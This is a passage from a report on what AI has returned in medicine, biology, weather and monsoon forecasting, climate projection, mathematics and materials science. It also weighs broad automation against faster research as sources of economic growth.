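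Each patient gets a different vaccine. A laboratory reads the DNA of the tumour and of healthy tissue and lists the mutations that only the tumour has. Machine learning and other software then rank the mutations by how likely the immune system is to recognise them. Moderna encodes up to 34 of the highest-ranked mutations in a single strand of mRNA, which prompts the immune system to attack cells that carry them.

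The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the machine learning, because it compared the vaccine plus Keytruda with Keytruda alone. To find out, Moderna would have to give some patients a vaccine whose mutations it had picked by a simpler rule. That would probably take another thousand patients and several years, and a company with a successful vaccine has little reason to pay for it. The trial does show that a treatment that uses machine learning can help patients. Since a human expert couldn't easily rank every patient's mutations by hand, the software may also make such vaccines practical.

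Most AI in hospitals does the more ordinary work of reading X-rays and other scans. DeepTech cites a 2025 count of 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised, of which 723, or 76 percent, were for radiology. Like the oxygen sensor, they save labour in a well-staffed hospital and provide something new where there is no radiologist. Scans suit AI because hospitals have millions of them and many questions about them have a clear answer, such as whether there is a lump in the lung.

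Training a model to choose treatments is much harder than training one to diagnose, because doctors can check a diagnosis but never see what would have happened to the same patient on a different drug. A model trained on old records may wrongly label a drug harmful because doctors gave it to the sickest patients, so researchers still need trials that assign treatments at random.

### AlphaFold and what came after it

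Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold is the best evidence on how a very successful AI system affects the research around it. Measuring a protein's shape takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, and biologists had measured about 130,000 since the 1970s. Google DeepMind published predicted shapes for 365,000 proteins in July 2021, and a year later the total had passed 200 million. Measuring that many would have cost about $20 trillion, so AlphaFold is a transformative application of AI as well as a use of it for discovery.

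Biologists kept measuring protein shapes after AlphaFold's release. They added as many to the public database as before, and leading journals kept publishing them. More than 60 percent of the shapes they added near the end of the study, in early 2024, came from data they had collected after the release, so they weren't just finishing old projects.

One reason may be that they like the work and have the skills for it. Another is that the predictions aren't perfect. In a comparison of about 100 proteins, which Hill and Stein cite, roughly 10 percent of the parts that AlphaFold predicted with the most confidence were in the wrong place. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a chemist may need to know its shape with a drug attached.

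AlphaFold's predictions made it easier for biologists to measure protein shapes. In the most common method, a biologist fires X-rays at a crystal of the protein and works out the shape from the resulting pattern, which is much easier when starting from the known shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, biologists solved just under half of the proteins with no known relative in this way. Afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of the study, biologists were starting from an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the proteins without a close relative that they solved by this method. AlphaFold therefore helped these biologists rather than replacing them.

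Hill and Stein then looked at the rest of protein research, such as work on what a protein does in a cell or how it is linked to disease. Before AlphaFold, only about 8 percent of the 570,000 proteins in a curated database had a measured shape. The predictions added little for those proteins but were new for the others. Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups changed between 2017 and 2024, using the same difference-in-differences method as the Danish study of chatbots.

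Hill and Stein compared growth rates because scientists had been publishing 9 to 18 times as many papers on the average solved protein as on the average unsolved one. If papers on solved proteins rise from 100 to 110, and papers on unsolved proteins from 10 to 13.4, the first group grows by 10 percent and the second by 34 percent. Papers on unsolved proteins have then gained 1.34 ÷ 1.10 − 1 = 22 percent relative to papers on solved ones, which is one of Hill and Stein's estimates. Their other estimates range from 16 to 25 percent, depending on how they count papers about several proteins, and by 2024 the gain had reached 35 to 40 percent.

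One of the new papers came from the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her group knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the shape of a sperm protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. That led the group to guess that three sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and its experiments confirmed this.

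Two further checks make it likely that AlphaFold caused the change. By 2024, papers on previously unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50 percent more often than papers on solved ones did. AlphaFold made no predictions for very short proteins, and research on slightly longer ones grew much faster than research on those, though there were too few proteins to say by how much. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) also find that AlphaFold redirected scientists' attention.

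But the results are relative, so they can't show whether scientists did more research in total or moved from the solved proteins to the unsolved ones.

Hill and Stein found no similar change in early drug research. They counted laboratory tests of whether a small molecule binds to a protein. In the three years after AlphaFold, tests on proteins whose structures were previously unsolved didn't increase relative to tests on other proteins. They could have missed a moderate increase, because researchers had run such tests on only 1 percent of the proteins and drug companies keep many results secret.

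Hill and Stein doubt the explanation that biologists had already solved the proteins that matter for medicine. A US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 percent of them. Hill and Stein think it more likely that knowing a protein's shape isn't enough, because a company also wants to know what the protein does and whether it causes disease. Research linking the unsolved proteins to disease had grown quickly by 2024, so drug research may follow. Saquinavir reached patients six years after biologists published the shape of its target, which was unusually fast because regulators hurried AIDS drugs through. At the same speed, the first drug against a protein whose shape AlphaFold revealed would arrive in 2027.

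### Are trials the bottleneck?

Many researchers conclude that clinical trials limit what AI can do for medicine. Hill and Stein write that even vast improvements in the earlier stages don't guarantee many more approved drugs in the short to medium run. DeepTech notes that laboratories are also a limit, because a model can invent millions of molecules in a few hours but a laboratory can make and test only a small fraction of them. More candidates may therefore just wait longer to be tested.

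The reply is that better predictions would mean fewer trials and a higher success rate. In the example above, 70 drugs entered phase 2 every year and 47 failed. If a model could spot half of those failures in advance, companies would run about 47 trials instead of 70, and about half would succeed. They would get the same number of drugs from a third fewer trials, and could use the freed capacity to test other drugs.

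But a model that rejects bad drugs will also reject some good ones. If it rejected one in five of the drugs that would have passed, patients would get 5.1 new drugs a year instead of 6.4, unless companies had enough other candidates to replace the rejected ones. They probably would have enough for a common cancer, but for a rare disease with two or three candidates, the mistake could leave patients without any treatment.

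Amodei is right that a drug with a large effect could get through trials faster, because it needs fewer patients. A drug with twice the effect generally needs a quarter as many patients to prove it. Zasocitinib cleared or almost cleared the skin of about 70 percent of patients, against about 12 percent on a placebo, and 15 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. But Takeda's phase 3 results cover nearly 3,000 patients, partly because trials also have to test safety. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, a company has to give the drug to about 3,000 people. A more effective drug doesn't change that, so AI would also have to predict rare side effects.

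Some trials also have to be long. Takeda could measure its main result after 16 weeks, but a company that wants to know whether melanoma comes back has to follow patients long enough for it to return. AI might find more early signs like the white blood cell counts in leukaemia trials, but researchers would first need long trials to show that those signs are reliable.

In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a summary of the pass-rate study, Jayanth argues that AI could improve results in phases 2 and 3 by helping companies understand what drives a disease and choose better targets. This is the most promising form of the reply, because about half of all failures come from drugs that don't work well enough. The 40 percent phase 2 pass rate doesn't support it so far, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, since companies chose those targets years ago with much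 weaker models. If researchers chose a target with today's models and designed the drug in 18 months, they would still need to complete animal tests and phase 1 before phase 2, so their phase 2 results would probably arrive around 2031.

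## What has AI returned in climate, mathematics and basic science?

AI has returned the most in sciences where researchers quickly learn whether an answer is right. Weather services now run AI forecasts every day, and in late 2026 AI settled two famous problems in mathematics. The returns are smaller, or harder to judge, in climate projection, the search for new materials and most of biology.

### Weather forecasts

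A conventional weather forecast is a physics simulation. The computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and records the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each. It uses the equations for moving air and heat to calculate how each box changes over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. Most clouds are smaller than the boxes, so modellers approximate them with simpler formulas.

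A learned weather model replaces the physical equations used in conventional forecasting with a neural network trained on past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which serves 35 countries, trains its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022. The network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error, using about 64,000 six-hour steps from the 44 years of data. To forecast 15 days ahead, the network runs 60 times, with each run after the first starting from the previous prediction.

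ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the centre's AI model, the AIFS, has errors 5 to 15 percent lower than its physics model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. Its rain forecasts stay accurate for up to a day longer, so a four-day forecast can be as good as a three-day forecast used to be. The AIFS is also much better at predicting where a tropical cyclone will go, but it tends to underestimate the cyclone's strength.

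One reason AI models forecast cyclones that are too weak is that engineers usually train them to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimetres of rain on either town A or town B, with equal chances. A forecast of 40 for A and none for B is exactly right half the time and wrong by 40 in both towns the other half, when its squared error is 40² + 40² = 3,200, so the average is 1,600. A forecast of 20 for each town is always wrong, but its squared error is only 20² + 20² = 800. The network therefore learns to forecast 20 for both towns, and this kind of averaging blurs its forecasts. The US National Weather Service changed the error measure in its AI model in 2026, which reduced the blurring and improved its forecasts of rain and cyclone strength.

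Learned models also take much less energy and computing to run. ECMWF (2025) reports that its AI ensemble, a set of 51 forecasts that shows the range of likely weather, is more than ten times faster than its physics system and uses about 1,000 times less energy. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three AI systems into use in December 2025, one of which produces a 16-day forecast with 0.3 percent of the computing its physics model needs. CBS News points out that such figures leave out the energy and computing used in training. *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* (Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues, 2026) included training and still estimated that a learned model uses 21 to 1,273 times less energy over a year. Some of the saving may come from lower resolution. ECMWF's AI system uses boxes 31 kilometres wide, while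 its physics model uses 9-kilometre boxes and so needs about 12 times as many to cover the same area.

Weather services still need physics models. The AIFS gets its starting point from a physics system that turns scattered measurements into a complete picture of the atmosphere, and its training data came from a similar system. NOAA also runs a hybrid of AI and physics forecasts, which does better than either alone, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

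In weather forecasting, using AI to cut costs also helps discovery, because the savings lead to better forecasts. A learned model costs so little to run that researchers can rerun it over decades of past seasons, see where it goes wrong and correct it. India's monsoon forecasts depend on this process.

### Monsoon forecasts in India

A farmer who plants after the first rains can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly text messages with the probability of lasting rain in each of the coming weeks. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the forecasts worked.

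The researchers first asked what a farmer already knows. In one region, past records give a 9 percent chance that the monsoon will arrive in the week after 26 June. But a farmer who has seen no rain by that date knows the monsoon is late. It is that late in only about one year in five, so the chance that it will arrive in the coming week rises to about 42 percent. A forecast that is only more accurate than the 9 percent estimate could still be worse than the farmer's own guess.

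AI models alone failed this stricter test for forecasts more than a week ahead. Aitken and colleagues therefore combined ECMWF's AIFS and a Google model with the statistics a farmer could work out from past rainfall. One week ahead, the combination's error score was about 15 percent better than that of the farmer's statistics alone. The advantage then shrank but lasted for four weeks.

The 2025 monsoon was a hard test for the forecasts because it reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts did about as well as in a normal year. But in seven of the 28 areas that received them, the rains had already begun, by the farming definition, before the first message went out.

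Nobody has measured how much money the messages made for farmers. Michael Kremer, a University of Chicago economist, estimates that they earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends, according to Precision Development's *Pioneering AI powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*. That is plausible because texts cost so little. If the programme cost 10 cents a farmer, or $3.8 million in total, each farmer would have to gain only $10 on average. But Kremer worked on the forecasts, so the estimate is not independent.

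Newspapers quote a much larger figure. *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that the World Bank credits AI forecasts with saving small farmers up to $560. The number appears to come from *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), a trial in 250 villages of a forecast from Germany's Potsdam Institute. Global Issues' *Indias Farmers Could Use Better Monsoon Forecasts* (2024) describes the institute's methods as "semi-empirical" modelling combined with satellite data, which is not the kind of AI that the 38 million farmers received.

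The trial is still the best evidence that farmers use monsoon forecasts. Burlig and colleagues randomly chose which villages received the forecast, more than a month ahead. Farmers who had expected the rains too early planted 22 percent less land and bought 30 percent less fertiliser. Their farm profits fell, but they earned more from other businesses and halved their debts, which raised their net savings by more than $560. Farmers who had expected the rains too late planted 15 percent more land and harvested 22 percent more, but on average their profits didn't clearly change.

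Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's profits can't show whether a forecast was good. A farmer who hears that drought is likely may sensibly buy hardy seed that yields less, and then earn less if it rains. They would judge forecasts by whether farmers change their decisions. This is reasonable for a single season, but a government that wants to compare forecasts with other uses of its money will eventually need to know how much farmers gain from them over many seasons.

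AI monsoon forecasts are spreading. India's weather service launched its own in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). Nearly two-thirds of the world's people live in monsoon regions, so the benefits could be very large even if each farmer gains only a few dollars. Few of those farmers could pay a developer for forecasts, so governments and charities provide most of the funding.

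### Why a changed climate is harder to predict

AI's success in forecasting weather doesn't carry over to projecting the climate of 2080, because nobody can check that projection until then. A weather service finds out within 15 days whether a forecast was right and can correct its model thousands of times.

Small errors also have far longer to build up. Suppose a network makes the air 0.0001 °C too warm at every six-hour step. After 15 days, or 60 steps, the error is 0.006 °C, which is too small to notice. After 50 years, or 73,000 steps, it is 7.3 °C, more than any warming scientists expect by then.

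A warmer world will also have conditions missing from the training data, such as an Arctic Ocean without summer ice. Learned models do worse when their inputs change, even slightly. ECMWF (2026) describes an episode of "rain pox" in its AI model, in which blobs of rain appeared far from any real weather system. One cause was that the centre had changed the soil moisture figures in the starting data.

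A larger change came in May 2026, when ECMWF improved how its physics system represents the ocean and the snow on sea ice. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI model was retrained with five months of data from the new system. Its errors for Arctic temperatures were still as much as 30 percent higher than before when compared with ECMWF's own estimate of the weather, though it generally remained better than the physics model when compared with measurements. This is not a direct test of how the model would handle warming, because only the description of the Arctic had changed. But the engineers could repair much of the damage because they had data from the new system, and no such data exist for the climate of 2080.

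Researchers could train a network on physics simulations of a warmer world instead. It would reproduce those simulations quickly, letting planners examine many more scenarios, but it would also reproduce their mistakes. A hybrid seems more promising. Google's model in the Indian forecasts keeps the equations for large-scale air movements and uses a network only for small processes such as clouds. The equations will still hold in 2080, but the network would have to predict clouds correctly in a climate it wasn't trained on.

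AI has so far improved weather forecasts for the next two weeks but has done much less for climate projections of the next fifty years. People who cite "climate prediction" as a reason to aim AI at science often mean both.

### Mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below one million, which is 130 more than the actual count of 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error at one million can't be more than about 550, and it sets a similar limit for every larger number.

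On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The people who maintain Lean certified it the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed five days after the release, and outside checks confirmed it too.

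On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation. For decades they had wondered whether every operation of a certain kind, called a bounded linear operator, keeps some smaller part of an infinite-dimensional space in place like this. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the paper constructs an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the proof.

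AI is progressing fastest in mathematics because answers are cheap to check. Suppose a model finds a correct answer once in 10,000 attempts. If a computer can check each attempt for one cent, finding the answer costs $100 in checks. If a laboratory has to test each attempt for $1,000, it costs $10 million. Cheap checks also help developers train the model, since a program can mark millions of attempted proofs without human graders.

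| Question | What settles it | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Is this proof correct? | A computer checks every step | One day for the Riemann hypothesis |
| Is this weather forecast right? | Measurements of the weather | Up to 15 days |
| Can this new crystal exist? | A laboratory tries to make it | Days to months |
| Does this drug work? | Three phases of trials, then review | 7 to 8 years |
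| Is this projection for 2080 right? | The climate in 2080 | 54 years |

A proof checker can't show mathematicians which problems are worth solving, or help them understand a proof of 17 million lines. The economic return is also hard to see so far. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof made all of them certain, which is a large spillover within mathematics. But no company can charge for it, and no product follows directly from it. The results are strong evidence that AI can make discoveries, but weaker evidence about how soon it will cure diseases, which also depends on trials.

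### Enzymes and materials

In biology, even a discovery made quickly can take years to become useful. The enzyme system that Anthropic's 950 agents identified in September 2026 resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

People also dispute who found it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and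 that its biology team can't read them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) in The New York Times.

The dispute affects how much the discovery is worth as well as who gets the credit. If the Copenhagen team was about to publish, AI brought the result forward by perhaps a few months. If the two searches were independent, their reaching the same system would also suggest that it is real. Either way, the benefit is years away. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in 2023, 11 years after scientists turned CRISPR into an editing tool.

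Materials scientists have had a similar argument about what counts as new. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), a Google DeepMind team led by Amil Merchant predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable, meaning they shouldn't break down into other compounds. The same year, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 predicted materials in 17 days.

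Chemists then challenged both claims. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded that the robotic laboratory had not made any new material. The predictions had put each element in its own place in the crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share places at random. After allowing for this, they judged that most of the supposedly new materials were probably already known. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed a sample of DeepMind's crystals in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found little evidence of any that were new, credible and useful.

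These criticisms concern systems from 2023, and today's models may well do better. But the objection about usefulness is harder to answer with a better model of the same kind. A battery maker needs a material that conducts well, survives thousands of charges and is cheap to produce. Predicting that a crystal is stable establishes none of these properties, so someone still has to make the material and measure it.

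### A study to ignore

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper that claimed to measure what happened when a large company gave its materials scientists an AI tool. For a while it seemed to give economists excellent evidence on what AI has returned in science, but it is discussed in Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, which notes that The Economist and The Wall Street Journal cited it and that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it.

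In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Privacy rules prevent MIT from publishing what its review found. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in a footnote to the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion.

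Its figures still appear in older articles and in forecasts that used them, so readers should check the source of any large estimate of AI's effect on industrial research. Without it, there is very little direct evidence on what AI does in company laboratories, because Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold mostly covers published biology.

### Does AI make science broader or narrower?

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026), the largest study of AI in science, analysed 41.3 million papers. It is the source of the earlier figures of three times as many papers and almost 5 percent fewer topics. According to Physics World, the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics.

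Scientists who used AI received 4.85 times as many citations as those who didn't and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But with AI, scientists engaged with each other's work 22 percent less, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many researchers work on the same popular topic but their papers build on each other less and overlap more.

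Their explanation is that AI works best where there is already a lot of data, so scientists who use it move there. James Evans told Brown (2026), in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, that this is fine if some people do it, but if everyone does, they compete over smaller and smaller gains. Each scientist gets the citations, while the loss from leaving a question unstudied is shared by everyone. That loss is a negative spillover, and a scientist thinking about the next grant has little reason to consider it.

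Riddle (2026) points out in *AI is helping individual scientists, study suggests — but not science* that the study can't prove AI caused any of this. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may both publish more and take up new tools sooner. Publishing three times as many papers also doesn't mean producing three times as many ideas. If ω, the productivity of scientists in the formula for new ideas, had tripled for everyone who uses AI, there should be far more evidence of it by now in drugs, crops and chips.

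Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) reach a more positive conclusion in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, which compares about 700,000 papers that used AI with 430,000 that didn't. They called a paper highly creative if it ranked in the top tenth on a score that combines novelty with citations. AI papers were about 5 to 12 percentage points more likely to qualify, depending on the measure, which is a large difference when only about one paper in ten qualifies.

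Whether papers that use AI are more novel depends largely on how novelty is measured. One measure is whether a paper cites journals that are rarely cited together, and the other is whether it introduces phrases that later papers reuse. Papers that simply applied an existing AI tool were 19 points more likely than other papers to cite an unusual mix of journals, but only 2 points more likely to introduce a phrase. For papers that adapted an AI model to a particular scientific problem, the differences were 12 and 10 points. Ding and colleagues concede that the 19-point difference may be partly or even largely mechanical. A biologist who uses image-recognition software on cells has to cite both computer science and biology, whether or not the paper contains a new idea.

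The two studies can both be right, because one counts topics across science and the other scores single papers. Suppose 100 laboratories each study a different topic. Thirty adopt AI and all move into five of their 30 topics, where data is plentiful. Their papers now draw on fields that are rarely combined, so they score as more novel, but the number of topics studied falls from 100 to 75.

AlphaFold probably broadened research because it gave biologists new data, whereas most AI tools analyse existing data. Hao and colleagues draw the same lesson and want AI that helps scientists collect new kinds of data, especially in fields that have little. Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, called AlphaFold "a real breakthrough", but he told Riddle that the predictions of AlphaGenome, a later DeepMind tool for interpreting DNA, were not worth the trouble of making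 sense of them.

Most of the papers in both studies also predate AI agents that can read, program and plan experiments in any field. Fengli Xu, who worked on the larger study, sometimes asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold would help their own research. Few people raise a hand, but 80 to 90 percent do when Xu asks whether a junior doctoral student would help. An AI that works like that student could be useful on topics with very little data, so the narrowing might stop or even reverse. The narrowing might also get worse if thousands of laboratories ask the same few models what to study next. Ding and colleagues cite an early sign of this in NIH applications, where proposals written with AI help were less distinctive but won funding more often.

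## Would broad automation do more good than faster research?

Automating ordinary work would probably raise total output more than speeding up research, because people do far more ordinary work than research. But an extra dollar of research seems to add more than an extra dollar of ordinary labour, and output leaves out most of the value of longer lives. Economists disagree about how much either kind of automation could speed up growth, mostly because they disagree about how soon machines will take over the tasks that only people can do today.

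Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the case for broad automation in 2025, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. They were responding to Amodei, Hassabis and Altman, who all expect much of AI's benefit to come through faster science. Erdil and Barnett agree that an AI that did all research, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they think the same AI would be worth more in the rest of the economy.

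### How much growth comes from research

US output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of this came from capital deepening, which means each worker had more machines, buildings and software. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) supplied another 0.8 points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 of that to research that private firms paid for. Erdil and Barnett use Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate that government research causes about a quarter of TFP growth, which is another 0.2 points. Research therefore explains 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or 21 percent. Erdil and Barnett credit the rest of TFP growth to better management, practice and firms learning from each other.

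Capital deepening explains about five times as much growth as private research does, and US companies spend about five times as much on capital as on research, $5 trillion a year against $1 trillion. This match suggests that firms divide their own money sensibly. But firms count only the gains they can keep, so the match can't show whether society would gain from more research.

Erdil and Barnett prefer broad automation mainly because ordinary labour is such a large part of the economy. In the United States, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, while they estimate that 1 percent more research raises it by about 0.12 percent. The country also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour.

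Their own figures can support the opposite priority, though. Suppose AI adds 10 percent to all the labour in a $30 trillion economy. Labour earns about 60 percent of output, or $18 trillion, so AI would do $1.8 trillion of work a year and raise output by about the same amount. Adding 10 percent to research labour would take only $90 billion of work a year, and would eventually raise output by 1.2 percent, or $360 billion a year. Broad automation adds five times as much but takes 20 times as much work. A dollar of ordinary labour returns $1, and a dollar of research labour returns $4. (Counting laboratories and equipment lowers the $4 to about $2.70.)

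As long as AI is scarce, research should get priority. If AI becomes cheap enough to do any amount of work, Erdil and Barnett are right that most of the gain will come from automating other work.

The return on research could also be higher. If research causes all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, their estimates imply that 1 percent more research raises output by about 0.3 percent, according to Epoch AI. That is still half the effect of 1 percent more labour, but in the example above, each dollar spent on research labour would return $10.

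Even 0.3 may be too low. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on an online forum, the evidence doesn't settle how hard ideas are to find, because firms may replace a product that has become too difficult to improve. For example, engineers might struggle to improve film cameras further, while the first digital cameras leave plenty of room for improvement.

### What the 21 percent leaves out

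The 21 percent depends on how economists divide up growth. They count a new computer as capital, although firms bought it because research had made it fast and cheap. Suppose research raises TFP by 0.4 points a year and firms keep investing the same share of output, so that capital grows in step with output. Capital's weight in production is about 0.4, and labour's is about 0.6. The growth that research eventually causes, g, is then 0.4 points from TFP plus 0.4 × g from the added capital. So g = 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67 points, or 35 percent of growth.

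Some of what firms learn from each other also began in a laboratory. For example, a hospital that copies a better operation from another hospital is using somebody's research. The table shows how much the answer changes with the counting method.

| What counts as the result of research | Points of growth a year | Share of the 1.9 points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett's estimate | 0.4 | 21 |
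| The same, plus the investment it leads to | 0.67 | 35 |
| All TFP growth | 0.8 | 42 |
| All TFP growth, plus the investment it leads to | 1.33 | 70 |

The 70 percent estimate is too high, because good management and practice raise productivity without research. The 21 percent estimate is too low, because it treats all investment as independent of new ideas. Something between a third and a half seems more plausible, which is a large share for an activity that takes up a few percent of GDP.

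Past automation and past research also depended heavily on each other. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower if US businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, even if the machines they already used had kept improving. Those machines would have made a few things ever cheaper, but the work that people still did would have limited overall growth. Growth also required machines to keep improving, which took new ideas. The combine harvester, for example, raised productivity because engineers designed it and farmers used it to replace dozens of workers.

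The 87 percent is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. Those figures imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms really automated at half the pace ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, and they give no figure for the lost growth.

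Growth figures also leave out most of the value of better health. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published a recent article by Charles Jones, suggests that AI's benefits to health and clean energy could matter more to people than its effect on growth. A rough calculation supports this. Jones and Tonetti expect AI to raise US output by about 4 percent by 2040, or $1.2 trillion a year in a $30 trillion economy. Charles Jones values a life at $10 million, so the extra output is worth as much as preventing 120,000 deaths a year, or about 4 percent of all US deaths. Most people who die are old, and economists value their remaining years at less, so deaths might have to fall by twice as much to match the extra output. Even so, medicine that cut deaths by a tenth would do more good than 4 percent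 more output, although GDP would barely reflect the gain.

Output figures flatter broad automation in another way, since they leave out much of what people lose when they lose their jobs.

### Which work would AI take over first?

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over most ordinary jobs before it can do all of a scientist's job. They looked at 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists. They guessed that six of these tasks, including writing articles and applying for grants, need only reasoning, writing or coding, but that only one of the five most important does. They also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need only reasoning, skilled use of a computer, or physical presence, and it classed much of the work as needing more than reasoning.

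To do a medical scientist's whole job, an AI would have to prepare tissue samples, run an electron microscope and keep a study on course for years. With those abilities it could also do most jobs in shops, offices and clinics, which employ far more people. Epoch AI adds that even after AI can do all research, it may speed up science mostly by doing other work, such as building the facilities that experiments need.

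The figure of six out of 14 is weak because only three of the eight tasks that failed are plainly manual: handling toxic materials, preparing samples and operating instruments. The others, such as planning studies and investigating the causes of disease, mix thinking with laboratory work, and an AI could do much of the thinking.

There are also reasons to expect AI to take over research early. Researchers are expensive, so replacing an hour of their work saves more money than replacing an hour of most other work. Regulators control much of medicine and transport more tightly than mathematics or programming. Research can tolerate failure better than most work when answers are easy to check, whereas an airline can't use a booking agent that gets 99 bookings in 100 wrong.

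The AI results of 2026 only partly fit Erdil and Barnett's prediction. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and a computer checked every step. At the time, call-centre employment worldwide was only about 5 percent below its peak, and most executives had reported no effect of AI on their staff numbers. In mathematics, major discoveries came well before mass automation of ordinary jobs. This doesn't refute the reasoning behind the prediction, because Erdil and Barnett counted proving theorems as a task that needs only reasoning. They expected explosive progress in the economy or in medicine to come late, and neither has happened.

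Biology looks more like the world they described, since people in laboratories still have to make and test the proteins that Claude designs.

Since 2025, AI has improved most at skilled computer work. Models now write programs, search databases and run analyses for hours, and in CoworkerBench, a simulated office job, the best models working alone did better than people with an AI assistant. Laboratories and offices got this ability at about the same time. In both, the tasks left for people are mostly physical work, dealing with other people and deciding what is worth doing. AI is taking over some tasks in each, so it no longer seems useful to ask whether it will automate science or ordinary jobs first. Firms are also slow to hand over many of the tasks that AI can already do.

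### Weak links

Even an AI that could do a third of all work might raise output by much less than a third, because the remaining work could be a bottleneck. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement between economists and AI company leaders largely to this point. Economists also call a bottleneck a weak link, like the rubber seal that stiffened in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986, however well its other parts worked.

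Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks weak links explain why US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines and the internet arrived. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing.

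Suppose thinking work accounts for a third of the economy and hands-on work for two-thirds, and call the amount of each 1 to begin with. One simple way to combine them is

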